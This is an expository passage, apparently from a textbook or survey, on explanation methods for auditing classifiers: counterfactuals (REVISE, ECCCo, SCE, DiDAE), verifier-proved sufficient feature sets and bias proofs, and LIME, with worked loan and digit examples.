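They first train a variational autoencoder on the same data as the classifier. Its encoder compresses each input into a short code $z$, and its decoder $G$ turns codes back into realistic inputs. The search then changes the code instead of the input:

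$$\min_{z}\ \ \ell\big(f(G(z)),\,1\big)+\lambda\,c\big(x,G(z)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives the desired outcome, labelled 1, and $c$ is the distance from the original client. The search starts from the client's code and takes small steps until the classifier labels the decoded profile 1.

This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the profile is possible. On a set of credit card records, an earlier method produced a counterfactual in which one client's latest payment rose from 80 to 6,010. REVISE produced no change that drastic, but for a neural network it generated a profile whose largest bill in six months (about 1,549) was smaller than its most recent bill (about 2,060). Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction themselves.

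A more serious problem for an auditor is that REVISE can find only inputs that the decoder can produce. Suppose a digit classifier labels any image a 7 when the top left pixel is bright. Real digits have dark corners, so a decoder trained on them will rarely produce a bright one. REVISE will return a neat 7 for this classifier, much as it would for a sound one. The autoencoder has learned what a 7 looks like, so the image will look right even if the classifier has not learned this.

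A separate model used in this way is called a surrogate. Altmeyer and colleagues object that the task of learning what realistic data look like shifts to the surrogate, so the explanation no longer depends only on the model it is supposed to explain. This objection matters little when REVISE is used to give advice, because an applicant wants a realistic goal and doesn't care which model made it realistic.

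### Energy: getting a picture of a class out of a classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues propose using the classifier itself to make counterfactuals realistic, to the extent that it has learned what realistic inputs look like. They start from two definitions, in which $y^+$ is the target class.

- A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from $p(x\mid y^+)$, the real distribution of inputs in that class.
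- It is faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$, the distribution that the classifier, with its parameters $\theta$, has learned for that class.

Faithfulness in this special sense concerns what the classifier has learned about a class in general, whereas the explanations discussed so far concerned the reasons for a particular decision.

A classifier doesn't normally supply any such picture. It gives the probability of each class for an input, and the definition needs the probability of each input for a class. The paper gets from one to the other with an idea from energy-based modelling. Just before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. The energy of an input is the negative of the target class's logit:

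$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x\mid y^+) = -\,\text{logit}_{y^+}(x), \qquad p_\theta(x\mid y^+)\ \propto\ e^{-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x\mid y^+)}.$$

Inputs with low energy are the ones the classifier associates most strongly with the class. To see some of them, the researchers use Langevin dynamics. They start from a random input and repeat the update

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j\mid y^+) + \epsilon_j r_j ,$$

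where $\epsilon_j$ sets the step size and $r_j$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The gradient term moves the input towards lower energy and the noise keeps it from always ending up in the same place. With tiny steps and unlimited time, the inputs would follow $p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$ exactly.

In the experiments, each run took 500 steps of fixed size. The noise was more than a hundred times smaller than the formula requires at that step size. Reducing the noise this way is common because it speeds up sampling, but it makes the samples gather near low points of the energy instead of spreading out over the whole distribution.

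In many ordinary classifiers, a logit can keep rising as the input becomes more extreme. The formula then doesn't define a probability distribution, and the samples only show how far the sampler got in 500 steps.

### Adding a penalty for uncertainty

The method built on this idea is ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals). "Conformal" refers to conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the correct label at a chosen rate.

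Conformal prediction needs some labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. For each case, researchers compute a score $s$, which is one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. They then find the value $\hat q$ that, say, 90% of the scores do not exceed. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.7 for the lender's classifier, so that a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. An applicant with a 90% probability of approval gets the set "approve". One with a 55% probability gets both "approve" and "refuse", so a large set indicates uncertainty.

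A search that follows gradients can't use a set whose size jumps from one label to two, so ECCCo uses a smooth version from earlier work by Stutz and colleagues. Each label belongs to the set to a degree between 0 and 1:

$$C_y(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat q - s(x,y)}{T}\right), \qquad \Omega(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_y C_y(x) - \kappa\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $T$ controls how steep it is. With $\kappa=1$, the penalty $\Omega$ is zero for a set of one label and grows with each additional label.

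The full search combines four terms:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ L_{\text{clf}}(x',y^+) + \lambda_1 d(x,x') + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'\mid y^+) + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The first term pushes the input into the target class, and the second keeps it near the original. The third moves it towards inputs that the classifier associates with the target class, and the fourth moves it away from inputs on which the classifier is unsure. The search needs no Langevin samples, because it can lower the energy of the counterfactual directly. It continues until the gradients are close to zero, because stopping as soon as the label flips would leave the counterfactual at the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain.

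### Scoring the result

Altmeyer and colleagues compare methods by two average distances, where lower is better. Implausibility is the counterfactual's average distance from real training examples of the target class, and unfaithfulness is the counterfactual's average distance from the Langevin samples.

Suppose the lender's classifier uses only two features, income and years in the current job, both in standardised units. Three applicants whom the lender rightly approved are at (2, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 3). Three samples drawn from the classifier for the class "approve" are at (6, 0), (7, 1) and (6, 1). One method proposes (2.5, 2.5) as the counterfactual for a refused applicant, and another proposes (6, 1).

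| Counterfactual | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2.5) | 0.71 | 4.28 |
| (6, 1) | 3.92 | 0.67 |

The point (2.5, 2.5) lies about 0.71 from each of the three real applicants and 4.30, 4.74 and 3.81 from the samples, an average of 4.28. It looks like an approved applicant, so a method judged on plausibility would offer it. But the classifier associates approval with an extremely high income and an average or slightly above-average time in the job, a combination unlike that of any real approved applicant.

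An auditor should prefer (6, 1) as a description of the classifier and treat it as a warning. The three real applicants are on average 1.14 apart, so a distance of 3.92 is large. An auditor who saw only (2.5, 2.5) would notice nothing wrong. The point (6, 1) shows that the classifier's approval depends on something other than similarity to people who were good customers, and that unusual applications deserve a closer look. It doesn't show that the classifier has treated any real applicant badly, because there may be no applicants in that region.

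### What the experiments found

Altmeyer and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, generating about 1.5 million counterfactuals for each tabular dataset. They used ordinary networks and joint energy models, which learn both to classify and to give real examples lower energy than samples the model generates. Joint energy models should therefore represent each class more realistically.

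These results are for ensembles of five networks on California Housing, a dataset of house prices. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches among combinations of features that account for most of the variation in the data.

| Method | Ordinary ensemble: unfaithfulness | Ordinary ensemble: implausibility | Energy-trained ensemble: unfaithfulness | Energy-trained ensemble: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
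| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| ECCCo without the energy term | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| ECCCo without the conformal term | 3.70 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Method of Schut and colleagues | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Smallest-change search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

ECCCo has the lowest unfaithfulness on the ordinary ensemble, but only by about 9% compared with the smallest-change search. On the energy-trained ensemble the gap is 18%, but REVISE does just as well as ECCCo. That makes sense, because when a model has learned a realistic representation of the class, a realistic counterfactual is also mostly faithful to the model. The energy term accounts for nearly all of ECCCo's improvement, and removing the conformal term changes unfaithfulness by only 0.01.

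The differences on MNIST are much smaller. For an ordinary network, ECCCo scores 0.243 on unfaithfulness, the smallest-change search 0.247 and REVISE 0.248, measured with a distance suited to images. The scores barely vary between runs, so the differences are probably not due to chance, but a gap of less than 2% is weak evidence that one method's images are more faithful than another's. ECCCo's images are also clearly less realistic than REVISE's, with an implausibility of 0.420 compared with 0.301.

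These figures cover only the counterfactuals that reached the target class, so they leave out REVISE's failures. On California Housing, REVISE reached the target class in 74% of attempts for the ordinary ensemble and 62% for the energy-trained one, while ECCCo always did. REVISE may have been at a disadvantage here, since it produced better digits when the researchers used larger search steps.

ECCCo's counterfactuals are poor advice because, on the ordinary ensemble, they required more than four times as much total change as those from the smallest-change search.

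### Using implausibility as an audit

ECCCo moves its counterfactuals toward inputs that the classifier associates with the target class, so they should look realistic only if the classifier has learned a realistic representation of that class. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals are plausible "if and only if" the model has learned plausible explanations for the data. If they are right, an auditor can run ECCCo on several models and place more trust in those whose counterfactuals have low implausibility.

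On California Housing, for example, ECCCo's implausibility is 1.94 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.69 for the energy-trained one. REVISE's is 0.58 and 0.59, so an auditor who relied on REVISE would see about equally plausible explanations of both models. Accuracy would not have revealed the difference either, since the ordinary ensemble was right on 88% of test cases and the energy-trained one on 86%.

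The pattern is less consistent on other data.

| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Energy-trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 1.94 | 0.69 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 2.16 | 0.94 |
| German Credit | 4.16 | 4.13 |
| MNIST | 0.40 | 0.45 |

"If and only if" is too strong a claim for the results on German Credit and MNIST. The tie on German Credit may be accurate, since the two models were right only 51% and 54% of the time and had perhaps learned very little. The MNIST result is harder to explain away, because the ensemble trained to represent each digit realistically did slightly worse.

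The verdict also depends on the version of the method. On California Housing, ECCCo+ reduces the ordinary ensemble's implausibility from 1.94 to 1.20, partly by restricting the search to patterns found in the data, which is a mild form of what REVISE does. The comparison between ordinary and energy-trained models also favours ECCCo, because energy training directly improves the quantity that ECCCo uses. It doesn't show that ECCCo would detect a more typical fault, such as a lender's classifier relying on postcodes, so low implausibility for that classifier would be only mildly reassuring. Later work at TU Delft also uses faithful counterfactuals in training, to give models a more realistic picture of the data.

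### Is it faithful to the model?

ECCCo lowers the energy of a counterfactual, and the method's score measures how close that counterfactual is to samples obtained by lowering the same energy. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a good result on an independent test. It isn't guaranteed, since the search also has to stay near the original input, but it mostly confirms that the search worked, without showing whether energy was the right thing to lower.

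The paper's appendix gives another reason for caution about the score. It compares ECCCo with an early version, ECCCo-L1, which penalises distance from the Langevin samples directly. The researchers seem to have measured the two versions against different samples or on different scales, so their unfaithfulness figures can't be compared. On the ordinary California Housing ensemble, ECCCo-L1 has an unfaithfulness of 1.23, against 3.71 for ECCCo (lower is more faithful). But when the researchers switch off the part that differs between the two versions, the counterfactuals have the same scores for implausibility, uncertainty and cost, to two decimal places. They are almost certainly the same counterfactuals, yet their unfaithfulness is 1.24 in one case and 4.05 in the other.

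The implausibility figures don't have this problem, but with ECCCo-L1 they hardly separate the two models, at 1.17 for the ordinary ensemble and 1.00 for the energy-trained one. Two methods that both aim to show what the classifier has learned about a class would therefore lead an audit to different conclusions.

There is also a mathematical objection to energy itself. A classifier turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

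$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\text{logit}_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\text{logit}_k(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$. This factor cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the energy becomes $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x\mid y^+)-g(x)$, where $g$ can be any function.

For the two counterfactuals from the lending example, let $g$ be a smooth bump that equals 10 around (2.5, 2.5) and falls to nearly 0 by (6, 1).

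| Classifier | Input | Logit for "approve" | Logit for "refuse" | Probability of approval | Energy for "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2.5, 2.5) | 2 | 0 | 88% | −2 |
| Original | (6, 1) | 5 | 3 | 88% | −5 |
| With $g$ added | (2.5, 2.5) | 12 | 10 | 88% | −12 |
| With $g$ added | (6, 1) | 5 | 3 | 88% | −5 |

The lowest energy has moved to the real applicants. Samples from the altered classifier would gather there, so (2.5, 2.5) would become the faithful counterfactual and the auditor would get no warning. Yet the two classifiers would classify every applicant identically. ECCCo therefore measures faithfulness to the model's parameters more than to its behaviour.

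Because $g$ cancels before the classifier reaches a decision, it isn't a reason for the decision. It therefore has no place in an account of the decision, even by the standard of Jacovi and Goldberg, who want explanations to match a model's reasoning and not only its outputs.

A better defence is that $g$ isn't arbitrary in a real model. Energy training fixes it, because the training objective compares the energies of real and generated examples, so ECCCo is fairly well justified for such models. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it places no direct constraint on $g$, and part of the energy depends on incidental details of the training run. Most classifiers that an auditor meets are trained this way.

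Replacing the energy with a quantity that $g$ can't affect doesn't easily solve the problem. The obvious candidate, the target class's log probability, measures only the classifier's confidence, which was high for all three images of a 7.

### Gradients and distances

The unfaithfulness score uses the gradient of a logit, so it doesn't work for decision trees or other models without gradients. Altmeyer and colleagues note that ECCCo's penalties could in principle guide a search that doesn't use gradients, but they had not tried it. The auditor has to ask the model's owner for the logits, because $g$ cancels in the probabilities and even exact probabilities don't determine the logits.

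Both scores also depend on the choice of distance. If an auditor measures income in euros and job history in years, income will dominate the distance, so the features need to be put on a common scale first. The paper uses straight-line distance for tables and a measure of structural difference for images, and notes that neither will suit all data.

Averaging the distances can also give faithful and unfaithful counterfactuals the same score. Suppose half the samples for a class lie at one point and half at another. A counterfactual midway between them has the same average distance as one exactly on either point, even though neither the data nor the model's distribution has anything in the middle. The midway counterfactual is unfaithful by definition, because it could not have come from the model's distribution.

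### Does the change work on a copy of the model?

Research on image counterfactuals has approached faithfulness without using energy. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, agree with the Delft group that the field has paid too much attention to image quality. In their view, a poor image that correctly reveals the features a classifier uses is worth more than a good one that doesn't. Unlike the Delft group, they judge faithfulness by how the classifier responds to a change. A faithful counterfactual should follow the main trends in the classifier's output and not exploit a local quirk.

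To test this, they train a copy of the classifier to imitate the original's outputs, starting from different random parameters. They then count how many of the counterfactuals that flip the original's prediction also flip the copy's. A counterfactual that depends on a quirk of the original's parameters probably won't flip the copy's prediction.

Results differ widely between methods. In one experiment, the classifier had to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the researchers had added a small copyright tag that tended to appear with smiles. The method DiME flipped the classifier's answer on 88.5% of the photographs, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy. The researchers' own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), flipped the answer on 94%, and all of those flips carried over. SCE searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier to avoid local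 quirks, so it is likely to do well on this test.

SCE also produces several counterfactuals for each image and makes each one differ from those before it. For a classifier that detected blond hair, some darkened the hair, while others made the face look more male. The changes toward a male face expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that won't hold when the classifier is used. A single counterfactual that darkened the hair would not have revealed this shortcut.

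Adding $g$ to the logits does not affect this test, because the copy learns only from outputs. The test is also less open to the objection to ROAR, which retrains a network on altered data, because a copy trained on the lender's answers should learn to penalise the same postcodes. However, the test ignores flips that work only on the original, even though they are facts about the original. An auditor who worries that fraudsters will craft applications to fool this particular classifier needs to know about those flips.

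### Must a faithful counterfactual be realistic?

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) sets out three conditions for a faithful image counterfactual $\tilde x$.

- It is a realistic image.
- Realistic images very close to it also get the new class.
- The change from $x$ to $\tilde x$ points in the direction $w$ that leads most directly across the decision boundary, so that $|\cos(x-\tilde x,\,w)| \approx 1$.

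Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, carry similar conditions over to classifiers of graphs, such as those that represent molecules.

The first condition, realism, conflicts with the view of Altmeyer and colleagues that an unrealistic counterfactual can be the faithful one. If a classifier calls every image with a bright corner a 7, an auditor most needs to see the counterfactual with the bright corner, but a strict realism requirement would exclude it. The argument for the condition is that a classifier will mostly be used on real images, and its responses to strange images are little evidence of how it handles real ones.

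Whether to require realistic counterfactuals should probably depend on the purpose of the audit. A lender's regulator cares mainly about real applicants, while someone testing whether a system can be fooled should drop the requirement.

In practice researchers can't check the three conditions directly, so they use substitutes, such as the test with a copy. The 2026 paper acknowledges that these can fail. For example, a meaningless pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data will also fool the copy. SCE seems to have benefited from this in a test on hair colour, where 96.5% of its flips carried over to the copy even though many of its images had masks or odd textures painted on the faces. Bender and colleagues therefore give more weight to whether retraining on the counterfactuals makes the classifier more accurate.

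DiDAE changes one feature at a time. It uses a dictionary of directions in a large image model's internal representation, each ideally standing for one recognisable feature. It moves an image's representation along one direction, staying within the range found in real data, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. A flip counts as verified only if the real classifier's output changes and a second reading of the picture shows that the intended feature moved.

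Verification matters because many predicted flips can fail it. In one experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut that made a classifier recognise fireboats by their jets of water. The water-jet direction produced 444 predicted flips, of which 92 passed verification. Another direction, which an automatic tool had labelled "hertfordshire", came second with 309 predicted flips, but only 4 passed.

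The researchers also examined a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars and had no planted fault. The directions that flipped its answer included graffiti, a shortcut known from earlier work, and one labelled "tracks", which was new. The pictures for "tracks" showed a view straight down a receding railway line, often with no train in it, and the classifier labelled the empty line a freight car.

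## Minimal sets of features proved to fix a decision

Unlike a counterfactual, which shows one change that alters a decision, a sufficient explanation lists features that fix the decision. If they keep their values, no allowed change to the other features alters it. The sufficiency score in the ERASER benchmark uses a similar idea, but a tester computes it by deleting the other features once. A sufficient explanation covers every combination of values those features could take within a stated range. Even one continuous feature can take infinitely many values, so the claim needs a proof because nobody can test them all.

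Let $f(x)$ be the class that a model gives to an input $x$, and let $B(x)$ be the range of inputs under consideration. A set of features $S$ is a sufficient explanation if

$$\text{for every } x' \in B(x):\quad x'_S = x_S \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x).$$

In most work on neural networks, $B(x)$ lets each feature change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. The set of all features always meets the definition but explains nothing, so researchers look for a minimal set, which stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. A minimal set need not be the smallest. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in which the first alone is a minimal set, and so are the second and third together.

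### Asking a verifier

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output. To check whether $S$ is sufficient, an auditor fixes the features in $S$ and uses the verifier to test whether any allowed change to the others can alter the decision. The verifier proves that none can, finds a counterexample, or times out.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. If the second and third inputs stay fixed while the first varies, the first hidden neuron, which has weights of 2, 2 and 1, must have a value between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges forward through the network puts the score for class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between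 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third inputs are a sufficient explanation.

In bigger networks these ranges become too wide and may overlap even when no counterexample exists. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The verifier can consider a unit being off and being on as separate cases, which gives tighter ranges in each. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of units split.

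The verifier needs the model's parameters, so an auditor without white-box access has to rely on the owner to run it, perhaps with a cryptographic proof that the owner did so honestly.

### Deleting features one at a time

The usual algorithm starts with every feature in the explanation and tries to remove them one at a time. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the decision stays the same when that feature and all those already removed can vary. The algorithm removes the feature if the verifier proves that it does, and keeps the feature if the verifier finds a counterexample.

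Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has an adequate income and either a job or a guarantor. One applicant has all three.

| Step | Free to vary | Held fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | Employed, guarantor | Yes, if income is inadequate | Keep income |
| 2 | Employed | Income, guarantor | No | Remove employed |
| 3 | Employed, guarantor | Income | Yes, if she has neither | Keep guarantor |

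The algorithm returns {income, guarantor}. If it had tried deleting guarantor before employed, it would have returned {income, employed}. Both sets are minimal, and which one the auditor sees depends only on the order of deletion.

One pass is enough, because later steps only let more features vary, so any counterexample found earlier remains allowed. But each step must start from the features left by the previous one. Either the job or the guarantor can vary safely if the other stays fixed. An auditor who tested them separately and then removed both would be left with income, which doesn't guarantee approval.

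Researchers usually start by trying to remove the features that look least important. On a digit classifier, Bassan and colleagues got sets averaging 153 pixels when they started with the pixels the network was least sensitive to, and 231 when they took the pixels in order.

Testing every pixel separately is also slow. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which tests features in batches. If the verifier can't prove that the decision stays the same when a whole batch varies, VeriX+ splits the batch in half and tries again. On a small network that recognised traffic signs, batches and a better deletion order cut the average time from 1,898 seconds to 251. The better order also cut the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356.

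### Proving that a protected attribute matters

Income is in both of the applicant's minimal sets, and she would lose the loan if only her income changed. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) proved in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that, for any classifier with yes-or-no features, changing a feature that is in every minimal set flips the decision. If changing income alone did not alter the decision, the other features would be enough to fix it, and removing the unnecessary ones would leave a minimal set without income. This contradicts the assumption that income is in every minimal set. For a feature with many possible values, the same argument shows that at least one allowed value flips the decision.

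Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or postcode, would alter it. They call a classifier biased if it would make a biased decision about anyone. They then prove two results:

- A decision is biased if and only if every one of its minimal sets contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a minimal set that contains a protected feature.

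Suppose the lender's classifier also accepts a favoured postcode in place of a job or guarantor. An applicant has an adequate income, a job and a favoured postcode, but no guarantor. Her minimal sets are {income, employed} and {income, postcode}. The first set proves that her own approval was unbiased, since she would have got the loan at any address.

The second set, {income, postcode}, proves that the classifier is biased. Because the set is minimal, income alone doesn't guarantee approval, so the classifier would refuse some applicant with an adequate income. Changing only that applicant's postcode to a favoured one would get them approved, because income and postcode together guarantee approval. An auditor can therefore prove that a classifier is biased even when the decision they examine is unbiased.

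Protected features can also substitute for each other. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also pass an entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich town. Changing only his sex or only his home town leaves him admitted, but changing both gets him rejected. An auditor who tested one protected feature at a time would miss this dependence, but a single verifier query that lets all of them vary would reveal it.

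An auditor looking for evidence against the classifier as a whole should leave postcode until last in the deletion order. By then many other features are free, so the decision is most likely to depend on postcode. None of this will expose a stand-in for postcode, such as the applicant's bank branch, unless the auditor treats the stand-in as protected too.

### How large the network can be

Proving that a set is minimal requires a counterexample for every feature in it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier methods could do this only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time, and the algorithm then has to keep the feature being checked. The resulting set is still sufficient to fix the decision, but it may contain unnecessary features.

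Bassan and colleagues make the queries easier by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score, so any proof about the smaller network also holds for the original. When a proof fails, they try the counterexample on the original network. If it changes the decision, the feature stays in the set. Otherwise the merging may have caused the failure, so they undo some of it and repeat the query. The smaller network starts with 10% of the neurons and grows by another 10% each time.

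The tests used MNIST digits, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and the German traffic signs of GTSRB. Each pixel could change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average number of pixels left in the explanation when time ran out.

| Dataset | Weights in the network | Pixels in the image | Time limit | Ordinary deletion | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 million | 784 | 100 seconds | 409 | 204 |
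| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 1,024 | 1,000 seconds | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 0.6 million | 1,024 | 10,000 seconds | 502 | 231 |

With no time limit, merging cut the average time from 208 seconds to 122 for a digit and from about six and a half hours to under three hours for a traffic sign.

FAME removes many features at once and, for most of its work, needs no deletion order. It computes a cost $c_{ij}$, the most that varying pixel $j$ could help a rival class $i$, and compares the total with the predicted class's lead $m_i$ over that rival. The pixels in a set $A$ can all vary together if

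$$\sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le m_i \quad \text{for every rival class } i.$$

Suppose the leads over two rivals are 10 and 20. Freeing each of three pixels could reduce the first lead by up to 2, 7 and 3, and the second by up to 8, 4 and 3. Freeing all three could reduce the first lead by 12, which is more than 10. Freeing only the first and third could reduce the leads by at most 5 and 11, so FAME can free both. It then recalculates the possible reductions over a narrower range of inputs, which often lets it free more pixels.

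On one traffic-sign network, FAME found sets averaging 322 pixels in about 7 seconds, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds to find sets averaging 338. FAME's sets could be smaller even though it had not proved them minimal, because VeriX+ can end up with a large minimal set if it deletes features in an unlucky order. On another traffic-sign network, with only twenty hidden neurons, FAME's sets were larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+.

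FAME also bounds how far its set can be from a minimal one. For each pixel in the set, it searches for a counterexample when that pixel is freed too. If it finds one, the pixel must stay, so only the other pixels could be superfluous. The bound is very loose. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, it left 104 pixels in doubt out of an average of 122, but VeriX+ then removed only about 9. The bound also covers only minimal sets inside the one FAME found, so the smallest set of all could be much smaller.

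Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on a deeper CIFAR-10 network, for which exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per image. The paper reports that this stage freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average but that the full procedure freed 241, which is odd because the extra step should only free more. By either figure, more than half the pixels remained in the explanation.

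The largest network De Palma and colleagues tested had 17 million parameters and 230,000 ReLUs. Ordinary deletion took about four hours per digit on average and found no counterexamples, so it didn't show that any particular pixel was needed. Their method, FaVeX, lets the undecided pixels vary as well, which makes counterexamples easier to find. It took an average of 74 minutes per digit and kept 457 of the 784 pixels, finding counterexamples for 207 of those it kept. These averages cover only three images, and the network had been trained to make verification easier.

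The lender's classifier has a few million parameters but only dozens of features, so it would need far fewer queries than an image classifier. That makes it a more promising case, although these experiments included no loan model of that size.

### What the proof does not cover

A proof covers only inputs within its range. If the range lets income vary by only €100, the explanation for almost every approval will omit income, however much the classifier relies on it. The auditor needs a range that fits the question, such as every postcode and a realistic spread of incomes. But wider ranges produce larger explanations. When Bassan and colleagues raised the allowed change on MNIST from 0.007 to 0.012, the average set grew from 59 pixels to 219.

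The range is at least explicit, and the guarantee holds everywhere within it. Anchors and SIS, two faster methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling, don't offer this guarantee. Bassan and colleagues found that the sets these methods produced were sufficient for at most 25% of images, even though the allowed changes were tiny. *VeriX* (2022), which introduced the predecessor of VeriX+, reports that only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits held for 1,000 altered versions of each image.

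The range may also include impossible cases, such as a 22-year-old who has held the same job for thirty years. This doesn't undermine a proof of sufficiency, because a decision that holds for every input in the range also holds for the possible ones. But it can make the explanation larger than necessary, and a proof of bias may depend on two applicants who could not exist. The auditor should therefore check that the applicants in the counterexample could exist before accusing the lender. Verifiers can in principle accept further conditions on the input, such as that nobody has worked longer than they have been alive. Conditions that rule out possible but very unlikely combinations are harder to write.

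An explanation with hundreds of pixels is hard to read, but its size can help show whether the network is right. Wu and colleagues found that explanations on MNIST averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier using only the explanation's size and the network's confidence could tell right answers from wrong ones 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the network to resist small malicious changes reduced the average for correct answers to 128 pixels. Length is less of a problem for loan applications, where even the full list of features is short enough to read.

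Having several valid explanations is a more serious problem for an audit, because the owner can choose which one to show. The lender could hide the bias by showing {income, employed} to every applicant who has a job and never mentioning {income, postcode}, even though each explanation would be true.

Darwiche and Hirth combine all the minimal sets into one formula, which they call the complete reason. For the applicant with the favoured postcode, it is "income, and either employed or postcode". A decision can have exponentially many minimal sets, but if the classifier is available as a suitable logical circuit, computing the complete reason takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Researchers can convert some neural networks into such circuits. For other networks, auditors should at least choose the deletion order themselves and try several orders, instead of accepting the one set the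 owner provides.

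## Feature scores and simpler models fitted to the opaque one

Proving that a set of features determines a decision requires the model's parameters and can take hours. Faster methods need only the model's outputs. The best known, LIME and SHAP, give each feature a score for its part in one decision. Another approach fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the opaque model's outputs on many inputs. These methods work on much larger models than a verifier can handle, but they prove much less, and people often draw conclusions that the numbers don't support.

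### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It assumes that even a complicated model is roughly linear near the input $x$ that needs explaining. The software generates altered inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$, runs the model $f$ on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_x(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i)-w_0-w^\top z_i\big)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

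The weight $\pi_x(z_i)$ is larger for samples closer to $x$, and the last term keeps the coefficients small. The score for feature $j$ is its coefficient $w_j$ in the linear formula that best fits the model's outputs on this weighted sample, though the model may behave quite differently at $x$.

Suppose the lender's classifier gives a 20% probability of approval to anyone earning less than €30,000 and 80% to everyone else. An applicant earns €20,000. If all the samples have incomes within €5,000 of hers, LIME's score for income is zero. If the samples are spread evenly from €10,000 to €50,000 and weighted equally, the score is a little over two percentage points for each extra €1,000. Both scores describe their samples correctly, but she can't learn from either that earning another €10,000 would raise her probability of approval to 80%.

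A simple model can also fit well on average but poorly close to $x$. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network on a two-dimensional problem and fitted a simple model around each of 50 points near the decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the simple model's probability and the network's was 0.054 over all the samples and 0.109 among the nearest ones. The nearest samples made up only 4.3% of the total, so they barely affected the average. These simple models did not use LIME's distance weights, which would have given nearby samples more influence.

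Burger also ran LIME itself on a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on US census data. For each of 250 people, the reference explanation used samples drawn from the complete records of the 150 people most similar to that person. The table compares these explanations with ones from other samples. The error is the mean squared difference between an explanation's predictions and the forest's output on similar real people. The reference explanations had an error of 0.0064.

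| Source of the samples | Top feature differs from the reference | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The same records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| The same records, with each feature shuffled separately | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling changed the top feature for a fifth of the people but barely changed the error. Two LIME explanations can therefore fit a model about equally well and still give different main reasons. LIME's own sampler did worse on both measures, perhaps partly because it generated unusual people. A detector flagged 36% of them as unusual, compared with 10% of real people. An auditor who uses LIME should choose samples that suit the question and check whether the top reasons stay the same with different samples.

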